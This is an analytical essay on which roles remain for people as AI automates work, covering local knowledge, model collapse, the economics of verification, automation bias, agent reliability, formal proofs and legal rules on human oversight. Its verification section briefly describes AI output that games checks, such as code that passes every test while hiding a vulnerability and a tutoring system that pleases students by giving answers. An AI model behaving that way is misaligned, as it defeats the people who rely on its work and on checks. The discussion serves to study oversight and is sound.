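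Accuracy can also mislead, because the system may shape the preferences it predicts and so make people more predictable. Suppose it correctly predicts the director's choice of market 70% of the time. It then begins each report with the market it expects her to choose, and after a year it is right 95% of the time. The improvement could mean that it has learned more about her, or that she has got into the habit of choosing whatever comes first. The company could find out by asking her to choose before she sees the report. Agrawal and colleagues suggest occasionally withholding predictions for another reason, to collect examples of human judgment that the machine hasn't influenced.

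### Local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that preferences and facts posed the same difficulty for central planners. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) responded to a recent argument by the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner that a planner with enough information could direct production efficiently. Hayek replied that nobody could ever have that information, because it exists only in scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces. It includes "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which cargo ship has an empty hold this week, and how much people's various aims matter to them.

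Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who also needs to know something about the rest of the economy. He learns most of this from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, although hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

Hayek believed that local knowledge by its nature cannot enter into statistics, because statisticians must lump together items that differ in place or quality. In a 2023 column in the Khaleej Times, *Would AI-enabled communism work*, the economist Daron Acemoglu took Hayek's view to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with local knowledge. But a system that reads every shop's receipts separately doesn't have to lump them together, so Hayek's reason no longer supports a conclusion that strong.

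Companies have been collecting local knowledge for decades. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) recall that in the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a central system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. From 1987 Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI extends this practice by turning more of what people know into data that headquarters can copy, including skills inferred from recordings of experts at work, and by letting headquarters process more data at once.

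They model a firm with N local managers, in which headquarters can process information about only K of the sites. Two other numbers matter. One is λ, which measures how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the site with others. The other is α, the fraction of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain without headquarters. If local knowledge can't leave the manager's head, the firm does better when managers own their sites. If it can, and the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to do better when

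λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, taking control from local managers is worthwhile only if coordination makes effort at least 2.4 times as valuable when headquarters can process 50 cafés, or 1.2 times when it can process all 100. A more capable system can therefore justify centralizing control even if local managers know as much as before.

Goldfarb, replying to them in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that headquarters also has hard-to-copy knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains. If AI makes that knowledge available to a café owner, she may no longer need the chain, and decisions could move outwards from headquarters. The two papers disagree about where decisions will be made, but in both, AI allows knowledge to move away from the people who first had it.

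Some knowledge will be hard to transfer to machines. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list reading faces, recognising rare cases and understanding unusual tastes, though they expect machines to keep improving at these. Other knowledge has not been recorded because nobody knew it would matter. The till in Lisbon shows that the cargo model isn't selling, but a shop assistant may have noticed customers measuring it and remarking that it won't fit in the lift. A camera and a microphone could have picked this up, but only if someone had installed them and the system could recognise what mattered. The distributor who talks only to people he knows could already give his information to a machine, but he refuses to.

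Of these, only the distributor's refusal is a reason to need a person. The others call for something in the right place, with good enough senses and the freedom to act on what it perceives. A machine can therefore be what Hayek called the "man on the spot". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention rovers on Mars, which must act for themselves because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive.

### Learning without fresh human data

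If AI systems write most of the reports, and developers train the next systems on those reports, each generation learns from the previous one's output instead of from the world.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on text, then trained each new version on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of differently coloured jackrabbits. They called this decline *model collapse*. One cause is that rare things drop out of the training data. If a phrase appears in one sentence in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample may never produce the phrase, so the next model can't learn it either. Unusual cases disappear first, and local knowledge often consists of such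 cases.

The result depends on discarding the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of it in each round, performance declined only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the old data in every generation with adding new synthetic data to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, reaching ten times its original level after ten. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its original level. Experiments with models of text, images and molecules showed the same contrast. Keeping old data can prevent collapse, but it doesn't provide information about later changes. A company's records from 2024, for example, wouldn't include a Portuguese import rule introduced in 2027.

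Some systems learn without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, was given the rules of chess and began by playing random moves against itself. It overtook the leading chess program after about four hours of training. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to reasoning. One model invented programming puzzles and solved them, while a separate program ran the code to check the answers. The model was rewarded more for puzzles it could solve only some of the time, which kept them from being trivial or impossible. It averaged higher across coding and mathematics tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of examples selected by people. However, it started as a language model that had already learned from human writing.

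Self-play avoids collapse because something outside the model corrects it. The rules of chess determine who has won, and running a program shows what it does. These corrections take little effort and are never wrong, which is rarely true of office work, where checking work can take as much effort as producing it. The bicycle company could have one model play a seller and another play Portuguese customers, and the two could negotiate a million sales overnight. If the simulated customers cared too little about the size of their lifts, the seller would learn to sell cargo bikes to customers unlike the real ones, and only sales to real customers would expose the mistake.

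### Contact with the world and with people

A loop needs information about the world, but much of what people now supply could therefore, in principle, come from other sources. The Lisbon cyclist's letter reported slipping brakes, for example, but wet cobbles reduce a brake's grip whoever is riding, and a sensor on the wheel could have detected this earlier. A system that maps the seabed could work for years using only sonar readings, although somebody would still have to want the map.

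Suppose the company can fit either a stronger brake that adds a kilogram or a lighter one that needs adjusting every month. Tests of the brakes can measure their performance, but can't show which drawback riders would rather accept. That preference exists only because the riders do, so the loop needs people as the source of such information, whether it comes through questions or observation of their behavior.

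The company may need to hear from only a few thousand riders, though. They could tell it nearly everything it has to know about brakes, and the design would be the same without input from the others. But when a choice belongs to one person, even a good prediction can't replace asking her. If 95 out of 100 violinists would accept the operation, the hospital still has to ask the next one.

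## Checking what machines produce

Once the violinist has said what she wants, someone or something still has to verify that the treatment plan will achieve it. Verification means establishing that an output is correct and does what people wanted. When asked what people will do once machines do the work, the most common answer is that people will check it. This is plausible because checking is often easier than producing, and many people have found a mistake in a report they couldn't have written. But checking gives people a lasting role only if they can keep pace with the machines and catch errors that another machine would miss.

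### A thousand reports a day

Suppose a company's agents write 1,000 market reports a day, and 20 of them are wrong. One employee can check 40 reports a day. If she picks them at random and never overlooks a mistake, she catches 0.8 wrong reports a day on average, and the other 19.2 go out. Catching all 20 would take 25 people like her.

The company could instead have a second model read every report. If that model catches 90% of the errors, two remain. This assumes that it is equally likely to catch any error, which may be false if both models learned from similar data. Both might have learned an outdated import rule, for example. If a shared blind spot accounts for half the errors, the checker misses those ten, catches nine of the others and leaves 11. Adding a second, identical checker hardly helps, because it would miss the same ten.

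| Checking | Errors that go out each day |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| One person, 40 reports at random | 19.2 |
| Machine checker with no shared blind spot | 2 |
| Machine checker that shares the blind spot on half the errors | 11 |
| Two such checkers | 10.1 |

The employee stops few errors, but she can find out how good the machine checker is. If she samples 40 of the reports it has passed each day, she will find an error about every 12 days if two a day remain, and about every two days if 11 remain. Within a month, she would probably know something was wrong, unless she shared the blind spot. She would therefore pass the removal test. But the precision of her estimate depends mainly on how many reports she reads, and hardly at all on how many the agents write, so a company producing a hundred times as many reports wouldn't need a hundred times as many people to do this.

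Random sampling is much less useful for catching rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a pattern common among AI agents, in which most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. If one report a month contained an error that would ruin the company, an employee who read a random 4% of the reports would catch one such error every 25 months on average.

### Why checking could become the bottleneck

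Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this problem. They argue that "humans will indeed be missed" after AGI, because somebody has to verify what the machines do. This is a reply to Restrepo, who concluded that people would not be missed. Their model is theoretical, and they don't estimate its quantities from data.

They rank all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. In the simplest version of the model, the task at position i has two costs:

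cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

K combines computing power with the knowledge available to machines. The expert's wage is w, and their experience is S. The remaining term, t, is the time until results show whether the output was right. A compiler reports some programming errors within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether she backed the right company.

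Companies automate a task when doing so costs less than the wage, w. They can afford to verify the output when verification costs less than a checking budget, B. These two thresholds divide work into four zones. The shares and examples below are made up.

| | Checking fits the budget | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine is cheaper than a person** | Safe industrial zone, 40% of tasks (adding up invoices) | Runaway risk zone, 30% (recommending markets for the next decade) |
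| **Machine is dearer than a person** | Human artisan zone, 10% (fitting a bicycle to a customer with a bad knee) | Pure tacit zone, 20% (building distributors' trust over many years) |

The *verifiable share* is the proportion of tasks in the safe industrial zone, here 40%. The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check, here 70% − 50% = 20 percentage points. The gap understates the danger in this case, since 30% of tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. As K grows, machines eventually become cheaper than people at every task. If checking costs stay the same, half of all tasks are then in the safe zone and half in the runaway risk zone.

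Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use machines in the runaway risk zone anyway, because the company keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm. Their examples include software that passes every test but contains a hidden vulnerability, and a teaching system that pleases students by giving them the answers. Both look like valuable output until the damage appears. In an economy full of such work, measured growth could be rapid while people got little of what they wanted.

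### Where the checkers come from

In the model, the supply of good checkers also shrinks as machines improve. People gain experience by doing routine work or by practising, and they lose some of it over time:

yearly change in experience = routine work + practice − d × experience

Experience therefore settles at (routine work + practice) / d. If people lose a tenth of their experience each year (d = 0.1) and spend half their time on routine work and a tenth on practice, their experience settles at 6. If automation cuts routine work to a tenth of their time, their experience settles at 2, and by the earlier formula each check costs three times as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the *missing junior loop*. For example, the bicycle company saves money by not hiring a junior analyst but can't find a senior analyst fifteen years later.

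A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others, cited as evidence, found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, while employment was stable or growing where AI mostly assisted people. This fits the theory, but the study measures youth employment, and nobody can yet observe how competent that generation will be at 40.

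Experienced workers also help replace themselves, because machines can learn from their corrections, as Agrawal and colleagues had noted. Catalini and colleagues call this the *codifier's curse*. Experts as a group might gain by keeping their knowledge to themselves, but each can expect someone else to sell it.

More practice could make up for the lost routine work. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a summary of the research, suggests that people could use AI to gain years of experience in months. However, Catalini and colleagues point out that if a simulation reproduces a task perfectly, a machine can learn the task from it too. Simulated practice can take people only as far as the limit of what is already known.

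People who already have the skill may also lose it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. It compared 1,443 examinations that doctors did without AI, some in the three months before its introduction and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced. But the study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, the loss would matter most when the AI missed a growth and the hospital needed a doctor to catch it.

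### The assumptions behind the model

Catalini and colleagues take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and assume that people do less routine work as machines become able to do more of it. Neither assumption is strange, but their conclusion that people remain the bottleneck depends more on their definition of human checking. They count checking as human only if nobody can yet reduce it to a measurement, and reclassify it as machine work once an automatic test can do it. By this definition, machines can never take over human checking, although the amount left for people could shrink almost to nothing.

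thinkingaides, in *Theory Slop*, a blog post drafted with AI help, objects that a system as capable as the one the paper describes wouldn't need people to check it. Catalini and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that the scarce thing is trust, not intelligence. An employer may recognise good work on sight and still be unable to inspect what a hundred agents do at once. That explains why the employer needs help with checking, but the help could come from another machine.

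Catalini and colleagues' model accounts for this possibility with a *correlation penalty*. When machines check machines, the model multiplies the rate at which systems drift away from what people want by a number much larger than 1. They assume this number rather than measure it. The example of the reports shows how much it matters. If the checker shares the author's blind spot on half the errors, 11 errors get through, but if the share is only a twentieth, 2.9 get through and the company would have little reason to hire more people.

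Slow feedback doesn't give human checkers an advantage over machines. In the formula, verification is expensive when results take years to arrive, because someone has to answer for the outcome all that time. But a person reading a ten-year market forecast can't predict the future any better than a machine can. The long wait is a reason to distrust the forecast, whoever checks it. A person may still have to answer for the forecast, but that doesn't make them better at finding its errors.

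### How well people check

So far, the employee in the example has caught every error in the reports she read, but real checkers do much worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two on decision tasks, and had better results on tasks that involved creating something. On average, they outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

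That last result is bad news for human checkers after full automation, when the AI would be better at nearly everything. But the experiments mostly used older systems, and many had people make a decision with an AI's advice, which is different from inspecting finished work.

Newer studies have found mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so those who had access to it missed most of the improvement it could have given them.

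In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary or AI-supported breast cancer screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each scan. In AI-supported screening, an AI first scored the risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group while doing 44% fewer readings. The trial shows that a machine can direct human attention well. But no group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial can't show how much the remaining radiologists added.

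People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they could have seen that it was wrong, a tendency known as *automation bias*. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

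If the employee who checks reports did only as well as those experts, she would catch about 0.4 errors a day instead of 0.8. She could guard against this by working out her own answer before seeing the machine's, but then she would be doing the analyst's job again and could no longer check 40 reports a day.

### Choosing what to check

She would catch far more errors if she knew which reports to check. Suppose half the errors were in the 40 reports the agents were least confident about. By reading those, she could catch ten errors a day instead of 0.8. This works only if agents are less confident about reports that contain errors.

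*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does. Narayanan's finding that reliability has improved much less than accuracy comes from this research. The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general office-like work such as searching the web and handling files, and on 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

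Recent models were better *calibrated*, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and a checker still can't use its confidence to find the 20% of its work that is wrong. To be useful for finding errors, the agent's confidence has to be higher when it succeeds than when it fails. Agents generally improved at this in customer service. They didn't noticeably improve on GAIA, whose open-ended tasks are more like writing a market report, and some of the newest models did worse there.

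Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether agents succeed at the same tasks each time. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

In Narayanan's example of two agents that are both 70% accurate, the one that always succeeds at the same tasks scores 1 for consistency, while the one that fails unpredictably scores 0.16. An employee could check each kind of report from the consistent agent a few times, then stop checking the kinds it gets right. With the unpredictable agent, a correct report last week is little evidence that today's is correct. Consistency was low for all the models.

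The test itself also contained errors. Earlier researchers had found faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answers in the answer key. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, the agents' measured calibration improved, because the test no longer marked them as overconfident for giving correct answers. The study used only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about office work. The researchers also used a language model to judge whether agents had broken the rules, so part of their check was automated.

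### What a formal proof can settle

Mathematics is the best case for automating verification completely. Lean is a programming language in which people or machines can write a mathematical statement and its proof. A small program then accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The program doesn't learn from data, so it can't have learned the same errors as a language model, and its results aren't affected by fatigue or the author's reputation.

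In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* described ten research-level problems that the company had given to a model, and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August, the company had published solutions to ten long-standing problems, together with Lean versions of the proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that none of the Lean versions contained "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing step. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model that found the arguments also wrote the Lean versions, but the small checking program, rather than the model, determines whether they are valid. Staff still helped to prepare the work, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that these staff "take responsibility" for its correctness.

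On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger collection. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families, each of which groups a principal result with its variants and consequences. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts differ greatly in how well anyone has checked them:

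- **With a Lean proof.** About 42% of the main results had one, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). For these, a computer can confirm that the formal statement follows from the axioms.
- **Without a Lean proof.** The other 58% depend on expert readers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes OpenAI's own warning that some of these results could contain problems.

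The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. A wrong sign is easy to miss in a long argument, but Lean would reject any step that depended on it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings, and that experts usually need months or years to accept a major result. If each family has one main result, about 216 lack a Lean proof. At two months of expert time each, checking them would take one person 36 years. Catalini and colleagues describe this gap between production, which takes hours, and human checking, which takes months.

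The same release also shows how the gap can close. Each Lean proof spares people most of that reading, and OpenAI plans to add more of them. Catalini and colleagues allow for this, citing mathematical proofs as a case of "easy verification", in which people can trust a result without understanding how the machine reached it.

A proof checker can't show, however, that the formal statement means what people intended. A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Mathematicians have studied for centuries whether any odd number is perfect. Suppose a machine is used to prove that no odd number above 1 is perfect, but its formal definition mistakenly counts each number among its own divisors. The sum is then always too large, since it includes both the number itself and 1. Lean accepts the one-line proof, but the proof doesn't show whether odd perfect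 numbers exist under the correct definition.

Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original question. This is far less work than checking the proof, because a theorem may take only a few lines to state, while the August manuscript runs to 249 pages. Another model could make the comparison, but no fixed rules determine whether two statements mean the same thing, so the risk of shared blind spots returns. Techno-Science adds that a valid formal proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important.

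Some office work allows similar checks. A company could require a proof that its payroll program never pays anyone less than the minimum wage. A program that never pays anyone would satisfy that requirement, so the company must also specify that everyone gets paid. But nobody knows how to formally state the claim that people in Lisbon will want a cargo bicycle, and a proof couldn't settle it because its truth depends on the customers.

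### Who reviews the research

All of these problems arise at once in peer review. Reviewers look for errors, but they also judge whether a paper is original and worth other people's attention. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan calls automating peer review "a trap", because researchers would give AI systems control over the direction of progress. He thinks reliance on benchmarks has already narrowed his field, because reviewers can quickly accept a paper that beats the best previous score, which leads researchers to work on problems that have benchmarks. He wants more human evaluation, even though it costs more, and would automate only the mundane parts of reviewing to free up time for it.

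The obvious objection to more human review is that reviewers can't do the job they already have. NeurIPS's organisers counted 21,575 submissions to its main programme in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020. The conference's own trials also showed that its reviewing committees disagree about many papers. If anyone with a cheap AI subscription can produce 100 papers before a deadline, as Togelius suggested, more human review may only tire reviewers further. In an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers also raised many of the objections that human experts later made.

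Some evidence supports a compromise. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) describes a trial at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. A system privately sent reviewers suggestions on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, such as making a vague criticism specific. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. Because people still judged the papers, the system did little to reduce the number each of them had to read.

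The case for using machines as reviewers is strongest for finding errors. If a machine spots invented references and impossible statistics more reliably than a tired reviewer, authors and readers gain from using it. The case is weaker for deciding what deserves attention. Disagreement between committees shows that human judgement is noisy, but there may be no correct answer for a machine to find.

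The noise in human review can even be useful. Suppose each human committee has only a 25% chance of accepting an unusual but valuable paper. If the committees judge independently and the author tries three conferences, the chance that at least one accepts it is 58%. If all three conferences use the same model and it rates that kind of work poorly, trying again won't help.

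## Authority and responsibility for decisions

If a model chose a conference's papers better than any committee could, some researchers would still want a committee to choose them. Many people also think a person should make decisions about prison sentences, dismissals and life-or-death medical care, even if a machine would make them better. If they are right, people should keep a role in these decisions however much machines improve.

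### The moral limit

Susskind distinguishes the *moral limit* to automation, which covers tasks that people believe a human ought to perform, from a preference for human work. A diner may prefer a human waiter, for example, but few people think it would be wrong for a machine to serve the food.

Susskind finds several reasons for that belief. Some people hold that only a person can bear responsibility for a decision. Others follow Kant in thinking that only rational beings exercise moral judgment, which a machine could only imitate. The philosopher John Tasioulas adds that when one human being judges another, their shared rational nature creates a kind of solidarity between them.

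In Susskind's view, how long the limit lasts depends on whether people care about the process or the outcome. If they want a human judge because humans pass better sentences, that reason disappears once a machine is good enough. If they would want a human judge no matter how good the machine was, the limit could last indefinitely. But he expects that as machines' results improve, even these people will come under pressure to reconsider whether they care about outcomes.

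He also applies the moral limit to a much larger task, making AGI act in line with human values. Most researchers assume that people ought to do this work. Yet the last step of OpenAI's 2022 plan for it was to have AI systems do the research.

### A sentence that a machine would get right

Suppose a court sentences 1,000 burglars a year. Parliament has set the purposes of sentencing and the facts that count. To measure errors, a panel of senior judges takes a sample of cases, spends a week on each, and agrees on the right sentence. Ordinary judges, who have an hour per case, differ from the panel's sentence by six months on average, are too harsh as often as too lenient, and often disagree with each other when given the same file. A machine differs from the panel's sentence by one month on average and always gives the same file the same sentence.

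Keeping the judges has a price. Their errors add up to 6,000 months a year and the machine's to 1,000. Half of each total is time that people serve in excess of the right sentence, so choosing the judges costs defendants an extra 2,500 months in prison, or about 208 years, every year. (The other half is time that people should have served and didn't.)

One of the defendants is a man of 22. The panel and the machine would both sentence him to 18 months, but his judge would sentence him to 24. Several arguments for leaving the decision to her are about outcomes. She may notice that he looks after his sick mother, but a better machine would too. She can explain her reasons, but machines may eventually explain theirs more clearly. Susskind points out that experts pressed for their reasons tend to appeal to instinct and judgment they can't put into words.

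The argument from moral judgment can take two forms. One is that a machine will overlook something morally important, which is another argument about outcomes. The other is that a court's sentence, even if correct, is defective when nothing in the court understands why it is correct. More accuracy won't answer this second objection because it depends on a claim about what machines are, and people who disagree about that claim will disagree about machine judges.

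Responsibility also matters partly for its effect on outcomes, since a judge who fears disgrace may take more care. Whatever the effect on outcomes, somebody should have to give reasons for the sentence, admit a mistake and lose office after enough of them. This requires a person, though not necessarily one for each sentence. Many legal systems protect judges from being sued over their sentences, so a defendant who thinks 24 months is too long appeals instead, and he could appeal against a machine's sentence too. The minister who installed the machine could answer for it in parliament. The minister would be able to explain why the court uses the machine, but perhaps not why a particular defendant got 18 months and not 12.

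Solidarity does require a human judge. She lives under the law she applies and could one day be a defendant herself. A year in prison means something to her because her own years are limited. This stays true however much the machine improves. But the defendant may not want her solidarity if it means six more months in prison. If he can waive it, he can trade it away like any other preference. If he can't, the court keeps him in prison longer for the sake of a relationship he doesn't want. A defender of the solidarity argument can reply that the court punishes in the public's name, so the public may insist that one of its members pass the sentence. That reply is much weaker for a company that dismisses an employee, and it doesn't apply to a market report, because writing one involves no judgment of a person.

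Responsibility and solidarity, and perhaps moral judgment, therefore survive, but they protect few jobs. Suppose the judge sees the machine's recommendation before sentencing. If she always follows it, removing her changes no sentence, so she fails the removal test. If she departs from it 100 times a year and improves only 30 of those sentences, defendants get worse sentences on the whole. Experiments in which people worked with a stronger AI make this second result likely. Anyone who defends keeping her must accept one of these results or argue that her power to refuse the recommendation matters even when she doesn't use it, which makes sense only if she really has that power.

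### What the law requires of the person

European and Californian law require a person to be involved in some automated decisions, but that person has to do less than the phrase "human oversight" suggests.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

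- understand a system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must then choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article obliges them to make each decision, or even review each one, so a person who is on the loop rather than in it can be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities.

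These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

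Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents or if another law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A human may therefore become involved only after the automated decision has been made, and only on request. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to a proposal under which the article would no longer have been a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the change was missing from a draft of the member states' first compromise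 text.

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, but may rely *primarily* on one if it directs a human to corroborate the decision. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the law more broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. The employer may not use the system's output if it can't corroborate it or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. An employer that relies primarily on a system must notify the employee in writing, and the employee can ask for a description of the data used.

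An earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to investigate independently. Legislators removed that duty, and the reviewer may now corroborate the decision with the same data the system used. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) notes that a broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors.

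In a press release from Senator McNerney's office, the head of California's union federation supported SB 947 by appealing to "the dignity of work", a reason unrelated to accuracy. But the law lets the human reviewer veto a decision only for faults in the system's output. A manager who finds the output accurate but thinks dismissal too harsh for a woman two years from retirement has no power under SB 947 to prevent it. If the systems became accurate enough, reviewers would always corroborate their output, and the review would no longer protect any workers.

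Two other California measures come closer to reserving the judgment itself for people. One bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The other bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*.

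### Effective and nominal authority

A person has *effective authority* over a decision if they have the time to consider it, the information to judge it and the power to refuse. If they lack any one of these, their authority is *nominal*.

Suppose a warehouse company's system recommends 60 dismissals in a day, and one manager has eight hours to corroborate them, or eight minutes each. One recommendation concerns a packer whose records show 40 idle minutes on each of five days. His scanner was broken, and he was carrying boxes the whole time. The manager can't discover this from the log, which shows the same 40 minutes the system reported. She would have to talk to him, which SB 947 permits but doesn't require.

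| | Time | Information | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who approves the hospital's treatment plans | A few seconds each | The plan, which he doesn't read | Yes |
| Manager who corroborates dismissals | Eight minutes each | The log the system used | If she finds a fault in the output |
| Judge with a recommended sentence | An hour | The file, and the defendant in front of her | Yes |

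In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. The comparison fits the judge well, but not the doctor. A crane operator can see the load, which moves only when he moves it. A reader who commented on the talk added that crane operators have regular training, a licence and an employer with insurance.

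Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green also found that promising oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that they might otherwise have had to justify. He proposes that agencies show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that there is evidence the planned oversight works, then submit both claims to public review.

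The EU's rules meet part of his criticism. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal*, a 2022 paper on the draft Act, found little in it about the responsibilities of overseers. The final Act at least requires them to have authority and support. But it deals with over-reliance by enabling people to stay aware of it, and the hospital's doctor might know that he approves plans too readily and still do so.

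Nominal authority can also harm the person who holds it. Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame for a failure in a complex automated system falls on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when the speed sensors iced over, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They received much of the blame, although years of automated flying had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

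If a dismissed packer sues, his employer can point to the manager who confirmed the dismissal. A company therefore has a reason to keep a person signing off on decisions even after it stops needing anyone's judgment, because the signature can change who gets the blame.

### Liability without a human decider

A company can pay for harm even when no person made the decision that caused it. Employers already pay for their employees' mistakes, and product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof that anyone was careless. An insurer needs to know how often harm occurs and how much it costs, but not who made the decision.

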